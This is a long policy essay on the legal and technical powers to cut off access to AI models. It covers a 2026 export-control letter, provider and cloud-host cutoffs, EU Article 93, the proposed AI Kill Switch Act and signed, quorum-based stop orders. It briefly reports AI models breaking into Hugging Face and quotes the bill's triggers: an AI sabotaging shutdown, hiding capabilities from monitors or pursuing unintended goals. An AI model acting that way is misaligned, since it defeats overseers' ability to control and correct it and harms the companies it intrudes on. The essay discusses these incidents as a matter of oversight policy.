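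The comparison is persuasive for a foreign student in Boston but less so for a user in Paris, because the exclusion concerns deemed exports, which take place inside the United States. For the user in Paris, Commerce would have to show that sending an answer abroad amounts to sending the model abroad. Distillation only partly supports that argument, because it takes huge numbers of requests. It might justify limits on heavy use or action against suspicious accounts, but hardly requiring a licence for one person's routine question.

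The statement of policy in the 2018 Act, as printed in the US Code, calls for regulating the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". This would help Commerce answer the objection that Anthropic merely sells a subscription, but the other side could reply that the policy still requires a release.

The Remote Access Security Act, however, suggests that BIS may lack the power to stop remote access. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power. A bill that hasn't become law is weak evidence, since legislators sometimes restate an existing power to remove doubt. BIS's own support for the bill is stronger evidence. According to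 WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had argued for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the law.

### From military intelligence to every foreigner

Even if using Fable 5 remotely is an export, Commerce still needs a provision that covers everyone it named. BIS created the military-intelligence controls in its 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. Section 744.22 applies to military-intelligence uses and users connected with Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries. Canada is not among them, so the section is unlikely to cover a software developer there.

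Mayer Brown accepts part of the government's case. The firm thinks press reports about the models' offensive abilities gave the finding of an unacceptable risk a factual basis in the public record. Commerce could add that intelligence officers don't sign up under their own names. If Anthropic couldn't tell a Chinese officer's front company in Toronto from a genuine Canadian customer, only a rule covering both would be sure to stop the officer.

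This argument is too broad, because it would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything a front company can buy. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The Harvard essay adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

The second provision, § 4817(b)(1), from the US Code section *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, has a different limit. It expressly allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", but the text on FindLaw confines them to technology identified under subsection (a), which requires a process involving several departments and a period for public comment. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the letter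 arrived. Commerce can't have completed that process after the launch, so it would have had to show that it had already identified a wider category that included the model.

In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed this process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. The law's text puts identification before interim controls. A defender of the order could object that interim controls are of little use if they have to wait for public comment, but they could still be useful between identification and a final regulation. This seems the more natural reading, although it leaves Commerce without a quick response to a surprise.

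The order is therefore easier to defend for some people than for others. Access by an Anthropic employee who handles the weights fits the idea of a release, and access by a Russian military-intelligence officer fits § 744.22, but access by an ordinary customer in Canada fits neither.

The Harvard essay also expresses doubt that the Treasury could have done better with its sanctions powers, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia. The statute behind those powers forbids controls on "informational materials", a phrase that arguably covers Fable 5's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

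### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, a case to which Anthropic was not a party. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act. Members of Legion's development team were in Canada and had lost access to Fable 5. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. It also planned to ask for a preliminary order against enforcement.

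Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and Legion voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July). The case therefore produced no ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export. Another short order could also end before a court decides that question but after the customer has suffered losses.

Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon have gone further, though they concern other laws. In February and March 2026, the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled in August that these measures were illegal. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She also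 described the government's official file of reasons as "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*).

In September, by contrast, a divided appeals court in Washington held in a separate case that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. A court could apply either kind of scrutiny in a future export case.

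Congress may not be able to rely on the courts to decide whether using a model remotely is an export. The Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, listed leaving the matter to the courts as one of Congress's options in a report of 31 July, according to MeriTalk. But Legion had already dropped its suit by then, and the litigation the report described was about the Pentagon's restrictions, so rulings in those cases would not settle the question.

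### The November rule on chips

BIS addressed remote access again on 15 November 2026, this time with a public rule about chips. It wanted to close a loophole that let Chinese companies use data centres in other countries to access advanced American chips they couldn't buy, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

Under the interim rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", BIS's measure of the combined performance of a group of chips. The data centre's operator also needs permission if it begins to serve such customers with chips it already has, because BIS treats the change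 of use as a transfer. A centre that already provides them with "significant" computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect.

This departs from the bureau's earlier guidance. WilmerHale quotes BIS's former view that renting out computing power falls outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In January 2026 Commerce still dealt with remote use less directly. One condition it set in the Federal Register for exporting certain chips to China was that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule makes serving those customers a reason to require a licence. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of the rule, because the Remote Access Security Act has not become law.

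The rule controls remote use only when it runs through an exported chip, so it doesn't fix the legal problem with the June order. When a user in Paris sends a request to Fable 5 in Virginia, no chip leaves the United States. The rule does suggest that BIS now takes a wider view of its powers over remote services. It also adds an is-informed provision that lets the bureau tell companies individually that they need licences to send specified items to certain people or places.

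Outsiders can at least examine this rule, since it states a threshold and identifies the countries concerned. BIS had not published it in the Federal Register by 18 November, so it was not yet in force. The public will have 60 days to comment after publication. BIS issued the rule but described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so it is less clear who decided on it.

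### Speed, secrecy and the threat of another letter

Officials have left open the possibility of repeating the June order. When Lutnick withdrew it, he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick gave no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate with testing that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

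Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, was more direct in October. When asked, he said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael tells The Information export controls can rein in AI labs* (Stan, 2026). He cited past limits on exporting encryption and said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. (The times that Axios and Anthropic gave suggest nearly three hours.) He said the public could rely on the president "to act with urgency" if a real issue arose.

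The argument for urgency is serious because, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, nobody can un-export a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. Some secrecy is also defensible, because a detailed public finding about a jailbreak could teach people how to use it. Neither argument justifies keeping the legal basis and scope of an order private after the model is off.

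The Cato Institute, which campaigns for limited government, sees a much larger danger. It argues that the executive can penalise an AI company without being bound by a specific statute, meeting a threshold, publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal. A president could then use this power against a company whose model he considered "too woke". Cato adds that the company cannot make a court examine the reasons because they stay secret.

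The Export Control Reform Act and its regulations set limits, and the objections to the June order rest on them, so Cato overstates the legal position. Legion could sue without having the government's reasons, and in the Pentagon case a judge obtained the government's file and found little in it. But Cato is right that the limits had little effect in June. Commerce acted first, the company complied within hours, and the order ended before a court could apply the law to it.

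BIS could act quickly without relying on private letters. Mayer Brown suggests that it could use 0Y521, a holding category in its control list, once it has worked out which technical features make a model a concern. Every developer could then read the same threshold. This wouldn't help with a danger discovered the same day, but the listing could replace a letter soon afterwards.

### What an outsider needs to check legality

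If Legion's developers in Canada lost access to a model because of another letter, they would first need the order's full text, including any annexes and later amendments, to find out whether it was lawful. A provider's summary is a poor substitute, because it may be narrower than the order, as Anthropic's was in June.

The developers would also need to know every legal provision the government relies on, since each has its own conditions. The House members asked Lutnick for such a list. With it, the developers could compare the order's scope with those provisions. If the order cited only the military-intelligence rule, they could ask why it covered Canada. If it cited the provision on emerging technologies, they could look for the public process that identified the technology.

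To judge whether the facts justified the order, someone has to see the evidence behind it as well as its text and scope. That evidence includes who tested the model, what they found and whether they applied the same standard to competing models. The House members offered to hear it in a classified meeting if necessary. A judge or committee could check sensitive evidence without publishing it, but the developers would have to trust the judge's or committee's conclusion.

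Finally, they need a body to appeal to that can suspend the order, or at least rule on it after it has ended. It also matters who may appeal. In June the recipient of the letter was negotiating with the government and publicly thanking it for its "ongoing partnership", while the company that sued was a customer that Commerce had never written to.

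## Other holders of the power: companies, cloud hosts, the EU and proposed shutdown laws

A provider's contract usually allows it to cut off a foreign customer without a letter from the Commerce Department. Cloud hosts have similar contracts. The European Commission has had an enforceable power to withdraw general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and several members of Congress want a shutdown power written specifically for AI. A foreign customer's chances of learning the reason for a stop, or of challenging it, depend on who imposed it.

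### Providers and their own terms

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies controlled from places where it doesn't offer its models, such as China. Its terms already excluded customers in those places, but a Chinese group could still buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Under the new rule, Anthropic won't serve a customer, wherever it operates, if companies headquartered in an unsupported region own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly.

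Anthropic presented the change as its own decision and cited no government order. It argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Anthropic's models to build competing ones. Anyone can read the policy, but a company that loses access has little chance of a neutral appeal. Anthropic interprets the ownership rule itself, and the company can only complain to Anthropic or sue over a contract that Anthropic wrote.

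A provider may also cut off access for commercial reasons. In June 2025 the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes programming software, complained that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News outlets were reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. The cutoff applied to Windsurf as a reseller, and its users could still connect to Claude with keys they had bought from Anthropic themselves.

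### Cloud hosts

A cloud host can cut off a customer even if the model's provider has no complaint. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* and two partner publications had reported in August that Israeli military intelligence kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that its review had found evidence for parts of the reporting. He added that the reviewers had used Microsoft's business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

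Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's services under its standard terms, without involving a court or regulator, and left the others running. It named the ministry and published its reason, which is more disclosure than most customers can expect.

In other cases the cloud host carries out someone else's decision. AWS revoked access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic had asked it to. A business that bought Claude through Amazon had its contract with Amazon, so it would have had to complain to a company that hadn't made the decision.

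### Two disputes about who decided

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the work of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and the US Treasury added the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the person listed. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

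Smith, however, said in June that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. A spokesperson said the company had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. When reporters asked what "disconnection" meant, the company declined to explain.

Both versions may be true, since Khan could lose his mailbox while everyone else at the court kept theirs. It is still unclear from them who disabled it. Microsoft could have done so, or the court's IT administrators could have removed the mailbox, perhaps because Microsoft had warned them about the consequences of keeping it. The legal pressure came from Washington in either case, but if the court removed the mailbox itself, Microsoft could truthfully deny having cut anyone off.

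The second dispute began when the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy on 18 July 2025. Nayara runs a large oil refinery in western India, and Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13% of the company. On 22 July, Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft's Outlook email and its Teams service for calls and messages.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that Microsoft had acted without notice and on its own interpretation of the EU's sanctions, although neither American nor Indian law required it to. Nayara also said Microsoft had blocked access to Nayara's own data even though Nayara had paid for the licences. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled, and Nayara withdrew its case. Microsoft said in a statement that it was talking to the EU about keeping the services going.

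EU sanctions bind companies established in the EU and business done there, but generally not an American company's business elsewhere. Whether they covered Microsoft's service to Nayara therefore depended largely on which Microsoft company supplied it and from where, details missing from the statement. Microsoft had reason to fear European penalties if a subsidiary in Ireland supplied the service, but Nayara's complaint looks stronger if the service came entirely from outside the EU. Microsoft's quick reversal suggests that it had some choice, although the EU may have reassured it privately.

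### Stops by request

Governments can also ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. If a company gives officials this early access and then postpones a launch, the delay is legally voluntary, even if the officials strongly encouraged it.

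When Anthropic didn't comply with the request made by phone on 12 June, the formal letter followed within hours, which showed how little a request may differ from an order. The next company to get such a call will know this, and if it complies straight away, the government will never have to name a legal provision. A customer in Madrid will then see only what looks like a product decision.

That customer would also find it hard to sue. The US Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing someone's speech on the government's behalf. To use that ruling, the customer would need to prove the coercion, which probably happened by phone. A court would also have to accept that losing a model restricts protected speech, and that American free-speech law protects a user in Madrid.

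### What the European Commission can require

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The request is therefore a stop order, unlike the telephone call in June.

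The Commission's AI Office would normally take other steps before acting to take a model off the market. It can demand documents from the provider and test the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and leave the model on sale.

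Article 93 sets loose conditions for withdrawing a model. Before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk that comes from the most capable models, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't repeat that condition for a withdrawal and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires proportionality, so a court would probably expect comparable evidence before upholding a withdrawal, but the article's wording leaves this open to dispute.

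A provider in California falls under these rules if it puts its model on the European market, but the stop would cover only that market. A company in Brussels would lose the model while one in Nairobi or New York kept it, unless the provider withdrew it everywhere, as Anthropic did in June. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as taking it out of service or disabling its use. For a hosted model, this amounts to closing access for European customers, but if the weights have been published, the Commission could stop only their official distribution.

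The provider has better procedural rights than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, though it can act without one in an emergency. The provider then has two months to challenge the measure in the EU's General Court. The measure stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it at the provider's request. Customers would usually have to prove that the decision concerned them directly and individually, which is hard when thousands of others have lost the same model. Article 93 itself doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests.

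A European regulator has stopped access to a model before, using data protection law. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and published the order. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it on 28 April after changing its privacy notices and age checks. The authority had no specific power over AI, but its order affected ChatGPT because the service can't answer people without processing what they type. Regulators without specific powers over AI may therefore be able to stop a model more quickly than the Commission can under Article 93.

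### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsors complain that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June, and they want a law that gives the government "clear authority and process" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

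The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the version dated 13 July that Lieu's office published, defines a system as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and took at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue from the technology but excludes revenue from other sources.

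The revenue test could leave out new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, Anthropic would not have been a covered entity for Fable 5 in its first months on sale, when the company knew least about how the model would behave in ordinary use. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, Anthropic would probably qualify. The Department of Homeland Security could settle which meaning applies, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year afterwards. A cloud host that earns enough from the model would also seem to qualify, since it operates the model and sells access to it.

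Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

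The secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement or have to consult any foreign government. Four kinds of event count:

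- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

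The last item is very broad. The bill gives examples, such as a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights or disobeys instructions in a critical-infrastructure setting, but doesn't limit the category to them. A shop's customer-service agent that issues improper refunds might arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the secretary could hardly shut down a whole model over a few refunds, but might still suspend the shop's agent even though nobody was in danger.

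The definition is also too narrow for its purpose. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in started in an internal OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the test legally ended once the models entered another company's systems. But the unreleased model would still be a problem, because the bill covers technology that a company offers to third parties.

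The June order fits even less well, because Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak through testing, and the feared use by foreign military intelligence had not occurred. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to both events. If Congress had passed the bill in 2025, Commerce might well have used export law against Anthropic anyway, since it doesn't take that power away.

### After an emergency order

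Under the bill, the company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm to the department that it had complied. The department would then have to check that confirmation.

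A foreign customer would at least learn from this notice that a government order caused the stop. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the order. The secretary would have to send Congress a report with the determination, the actions ordered and the company's name, but the bill sets no deadline. Information the company submits would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Because these rights belong to the company, Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, would have had to look for a way to challenge it under general administrative law. Companies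 that disobeyed an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing, and up to $2 million a day for breaking the other requirements.

The text sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so an order could outlast the incident that led to it. The company would have to persuade the same secretary to lift it or win in court. The June order ended after 18 days through negotiation, not because a rule required it.

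### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who may use an AI kill switch, what it shuts off or when its use is justified. The first objection is only partly fair to this bill, which names an official and the people that official must consult. The other two are stronger, because an order could mean anything from slowing one account to closing a model worldwide, and a phrase as loose as "unintended goal" could justify it.

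Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were very unlikely to be able to use the power immediately against a cyber intrusion, and were "far more likely" to use it wrongly. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is plausible, because an intrusion can be over before the secretary has finished consulting. But some of the agents in this summer's incidents went on working for days, long enough for an order to reach the company. The legal minimum would also be new. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, says no law currently guarantees that these companies can shut their models down.

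An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, warns that compulsory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for which it would have held spare keys. The comparison is weaker than the title implies, because the government would hold no key to the models. Still, attackers would have reason to target a switch that can disable a model used by hospitals and power companies, whoever holds it. Providers already have such switches, so the bill would matter mostly because it requires companies to keep them ready, and a thief or a forger might also find a ready switch useful.

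Lieu disputes the complaint that the bill would hold back innovation. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he told CNBC in August, in an interview reproduced in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He compared the bill with crash testing for cars. He also said it would not affect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't repair copies that other people have changed. He is right about copies on people's own computers, but the bill does not exempt companies that host open-weight models for paying customers, so a large enough host might still be covered.

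### Rival proposals

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the developer would decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul blocked it by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for prescribing drugs. The Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

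The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike Lieu's bill, it would let the government act before the harm, and it covers development as well as use, so it could apply to an unreleased model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and they have yet to settle how far it should override state laws. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws in force, but a week later Broadband Breakfast had seen no bill text to match it.

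The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, aims to stop dangerous models before anyone depends on them. Developers would have to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. MeriTalk reports that the company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Foreign customers would not lose a working service under this bill, but they might wait longer for a new one without learning why.

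In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model's release. The company could challenge the decision there, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described any such law as unlikely to pass, because President Trump had said that existing powers were adequate. Lieu still hopes to pass his bill before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it fails, he or someone else would have to introduce it again, though he will by then be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

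According to Mondaq, a British MP proposed an amendment to pending legislation to deal with AI that escapes human control. In September the government rejected calls for a kill switch. The existing Export Control Act 2002 doesn't mention AI, but it covers military and dual-use technology in terms that could include it. The Act mainly controls what leaves the country, so it would do little to stop a British company from using an American model.

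### A hospital in France

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an American provider's model to summarise patients' records. The hospital buys access from the European subsidiary of an American cloud host, and the model runs in the host's data centre in Ireland. One morning the summaries stop. The table lists who could have decided to cut off access.

| Who may decide | On what basis | Who cuts the access | Who can challenge it |
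|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Its agreement with the cloud host | The cloud host, at the provider's request | The host; the hospital can complain only to the host |
| The cloud host | Its contract with the hospital | The cloud host | The hospital, under the contract |
| The US Commerce Department | Export control law, in a disputed reading | The provider, which then asks the host | The provider, and perhaps a customer, in a US court |
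| The US Department of Homeland Security | H.R. 9917, if Congress passes it | The provider or the host, whichever receives the order | The company that receives the order |
| The European Commission | Article 93 of the AI Act | The provider, through the host | The provider, in the EU's courts |
| The French or Irish data protection authority | EU data protection law | The hospital or the host | Whoever receives the order, in a national court |

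The hospital may also have exceeded its quota or let a key expire, which it should check first.

Suppose Commerce sends the provider another letter like the one in June, and the European Commission thinks it is unjustified. The provider's executives and most of its assets are in the United States, so it will almost certainly obey and ask the cloud host to revoke access in Ireland. The Commission has no good way to reverse this, because Article 93 lets it take a model off the market but does not let it make a provider keep one there.

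The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with listed American sanctions laws, which have long concerned mainly Cuba and Iran. In 2021, in a case about an Iranian bank's telephone contracts in Hamburg, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban can apply even if no American authority has ordered the company to act. The Commission could try to add the law behind the new letter to the list. The host's Irish subsidiary would then risk breaking European law if it cut off the hospital, and its American parent might risk penalties at home if it didn't. But adding a law takes time, and the provider in California would not be bound in the same way. If the provider withdrew its permission to use the model, the subsidiary could hardly keep the service running.

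Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. If Microsoft were the hospital's host, it could keep that promise in full and the hospital could still lose the model, because an order like the one in June goes to the provider, and the host receives only a request from the provider.

If the Commission instead required the provider to withdraw the model from the European market and Washington objected, the provider could comply in Europe and keep serving everyone else. American officials could threaten tariffs or complain in trade talks, but export control law lets them forbid a sale, not compel one. The hospital would lose its model whichever government ordered the cutoff, because each can stop the service but cannot easily make it continue. A French court might order the cloud host to honour its contract, and a lawsuit seems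 to have helped Nayara. But if the provider has closed access on a government's order, the host would probably argue that it can no longer supply what it sold.

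## Checking that a stop order is genuine

In mid-2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police officers. The hackers had forged "emergency data requests", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Meta Gave Data to Hackers Who Forged Legal Requests* (2022). Police normally need a search warrant or a judge's subpoena to get such data, but an emergency request requires no court order, so that police can act quickly when someone may be in danger. Without a court order, the companies' staff had little to check except the request itself.

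Hackers posing as law enforcement officials targeted many technology companies in a campaign that began as early as January 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*. Researchers suspected that some of the hackers were minors in Britain and the United States. According to The Verge's *Apple And Meta Shared Data With Hackers*, the chat service Discord admitted to the news site Krebs on Security that it had also answered a forged request. Krebs reported that hackers sent such requests from police email accounts they had broken into, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed the forgery. Apple's guidelines said only that it "may" contact the officer's supervisor for confirmation.

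A forged stop order could exploit the same urgency as a real one. In June, Anthropic had been talking to officials for hours before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, so it had little reason to doubt that the letter was real. A night-shift engineer at a cloud host in Frankfurt who gets an unexpected email from "the Commerce Department" has much less evidence that it is genuine. The engineer's best defence is to ring the department on a number found independently of the email. This takes a few minutes if somebody answers, but nobody may answer late on a Friday. The call also gives customers no evidence that they can check themselves.

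### Signatures and a register of signers

A digital signature lets anyone check an order without a phone call. The issuing office creates a pair of linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. The check then takes three steps:

1. The office's software computes a hash of the order, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma.
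2. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and the office sends it with the order.
3. The recipient computes the hash of the text that arrived and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches it.

A match shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. The recipient must also know whose key it is, because a hacker can create a pair of keys and label them "BIS". A public register solves this by listing each office that may issue stop orders, its public key and the dates on which the key is valid. EU countries already publish "trusted lists" of companies that can issue certificates for official electronic signatures. The US Government Publishing Office signs the regulations it puts online, but a private letter to one company doesn't pass through that office.

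The register could also record which kinds of order each office may give. If it listed Italy's data protection authority only for services in Italy, a provider's software could reject an order signed by that authority to close a service in Brazil. This would catch orders that clearly exceed an office's powers, but not orders that rely on a disputed reading of a law.

A digital signature remains valid after the order it signs has expired or been withdrawn. Commerce withdrew the June letter on 30 June, but if the department had signed it digitally, a prankster could resend the same file to Anthropic in December and the signature would still match. An order therefore needs a serial number and an expiry date, and the recipient needs a way to look up whether the issuing office has withdrawn it.

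Orders also pass from one company to another. AWS cut off Fable 5 at Anthropic's request, so it would have needed Anthropic's signature as well as a signed copy of Commerce's letter to authenticate that request.

### What a launch code proves

The armed forces had to check that orders were genuine long before AI companies did. An American president who wants to launch nuclear weapons proves his identity to military commanders with a code printed on a card. The commanders send the launch crews a short coded message, and two officers compare it with codes kept in a locked safe. Many nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, first to weapons stationed in Europe.

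These codes protect against an impostor or a rogue crew, but not against a real president who gives an unlawful order, because his code works whether or not the order is lawful. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. American officers have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, but they have to recognise one from what they know of the circumstances.

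A provider usually has more time than a launch crew to check an order, and it has lawyers. But even if Anthropic had immediately confirmed who sent the June letter, it would still have had to work out whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

### How many people should have to sign?

If a stop order needs only one key, anyone who steals that key can issue an order, and a real order has to wait when the keyholder can't be reached. A quorum spreads the risk by requiring signatures from at least k of n named parties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for AI chips that enforce rules, gives a simple procedure for checking a quorum. The software goes through the signatures one at a time, skips any from a party that isn't on the list or that it has already counted, and tests the rest against the listed public keys. It accepts the message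 once it has k valid signatures.

Each party can vouch for something different. *Supporting Multiparty Signing over Named Data Networking* (2021) describes a technician who wants to update equipment at a solar power site. The manufacturer's quality department signs to confirm that the update is ready for release, the site's operators sign to show they know the equipment will be offline, and the owner signs to accept the possible loss of production. For a stop order, a legal office could sign to confirm the power to act, and a testing body could sign to confirm the evidence.

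To see how quorum size matters, suppose five people hold one key each. Using invented numbers, each key has a 5% chance of being in the wrong hands and each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable, all independently. An attacker who has enough keys uses them, causing a false stop. If too few holders can be reached to sign a real order, there is a missed stop.

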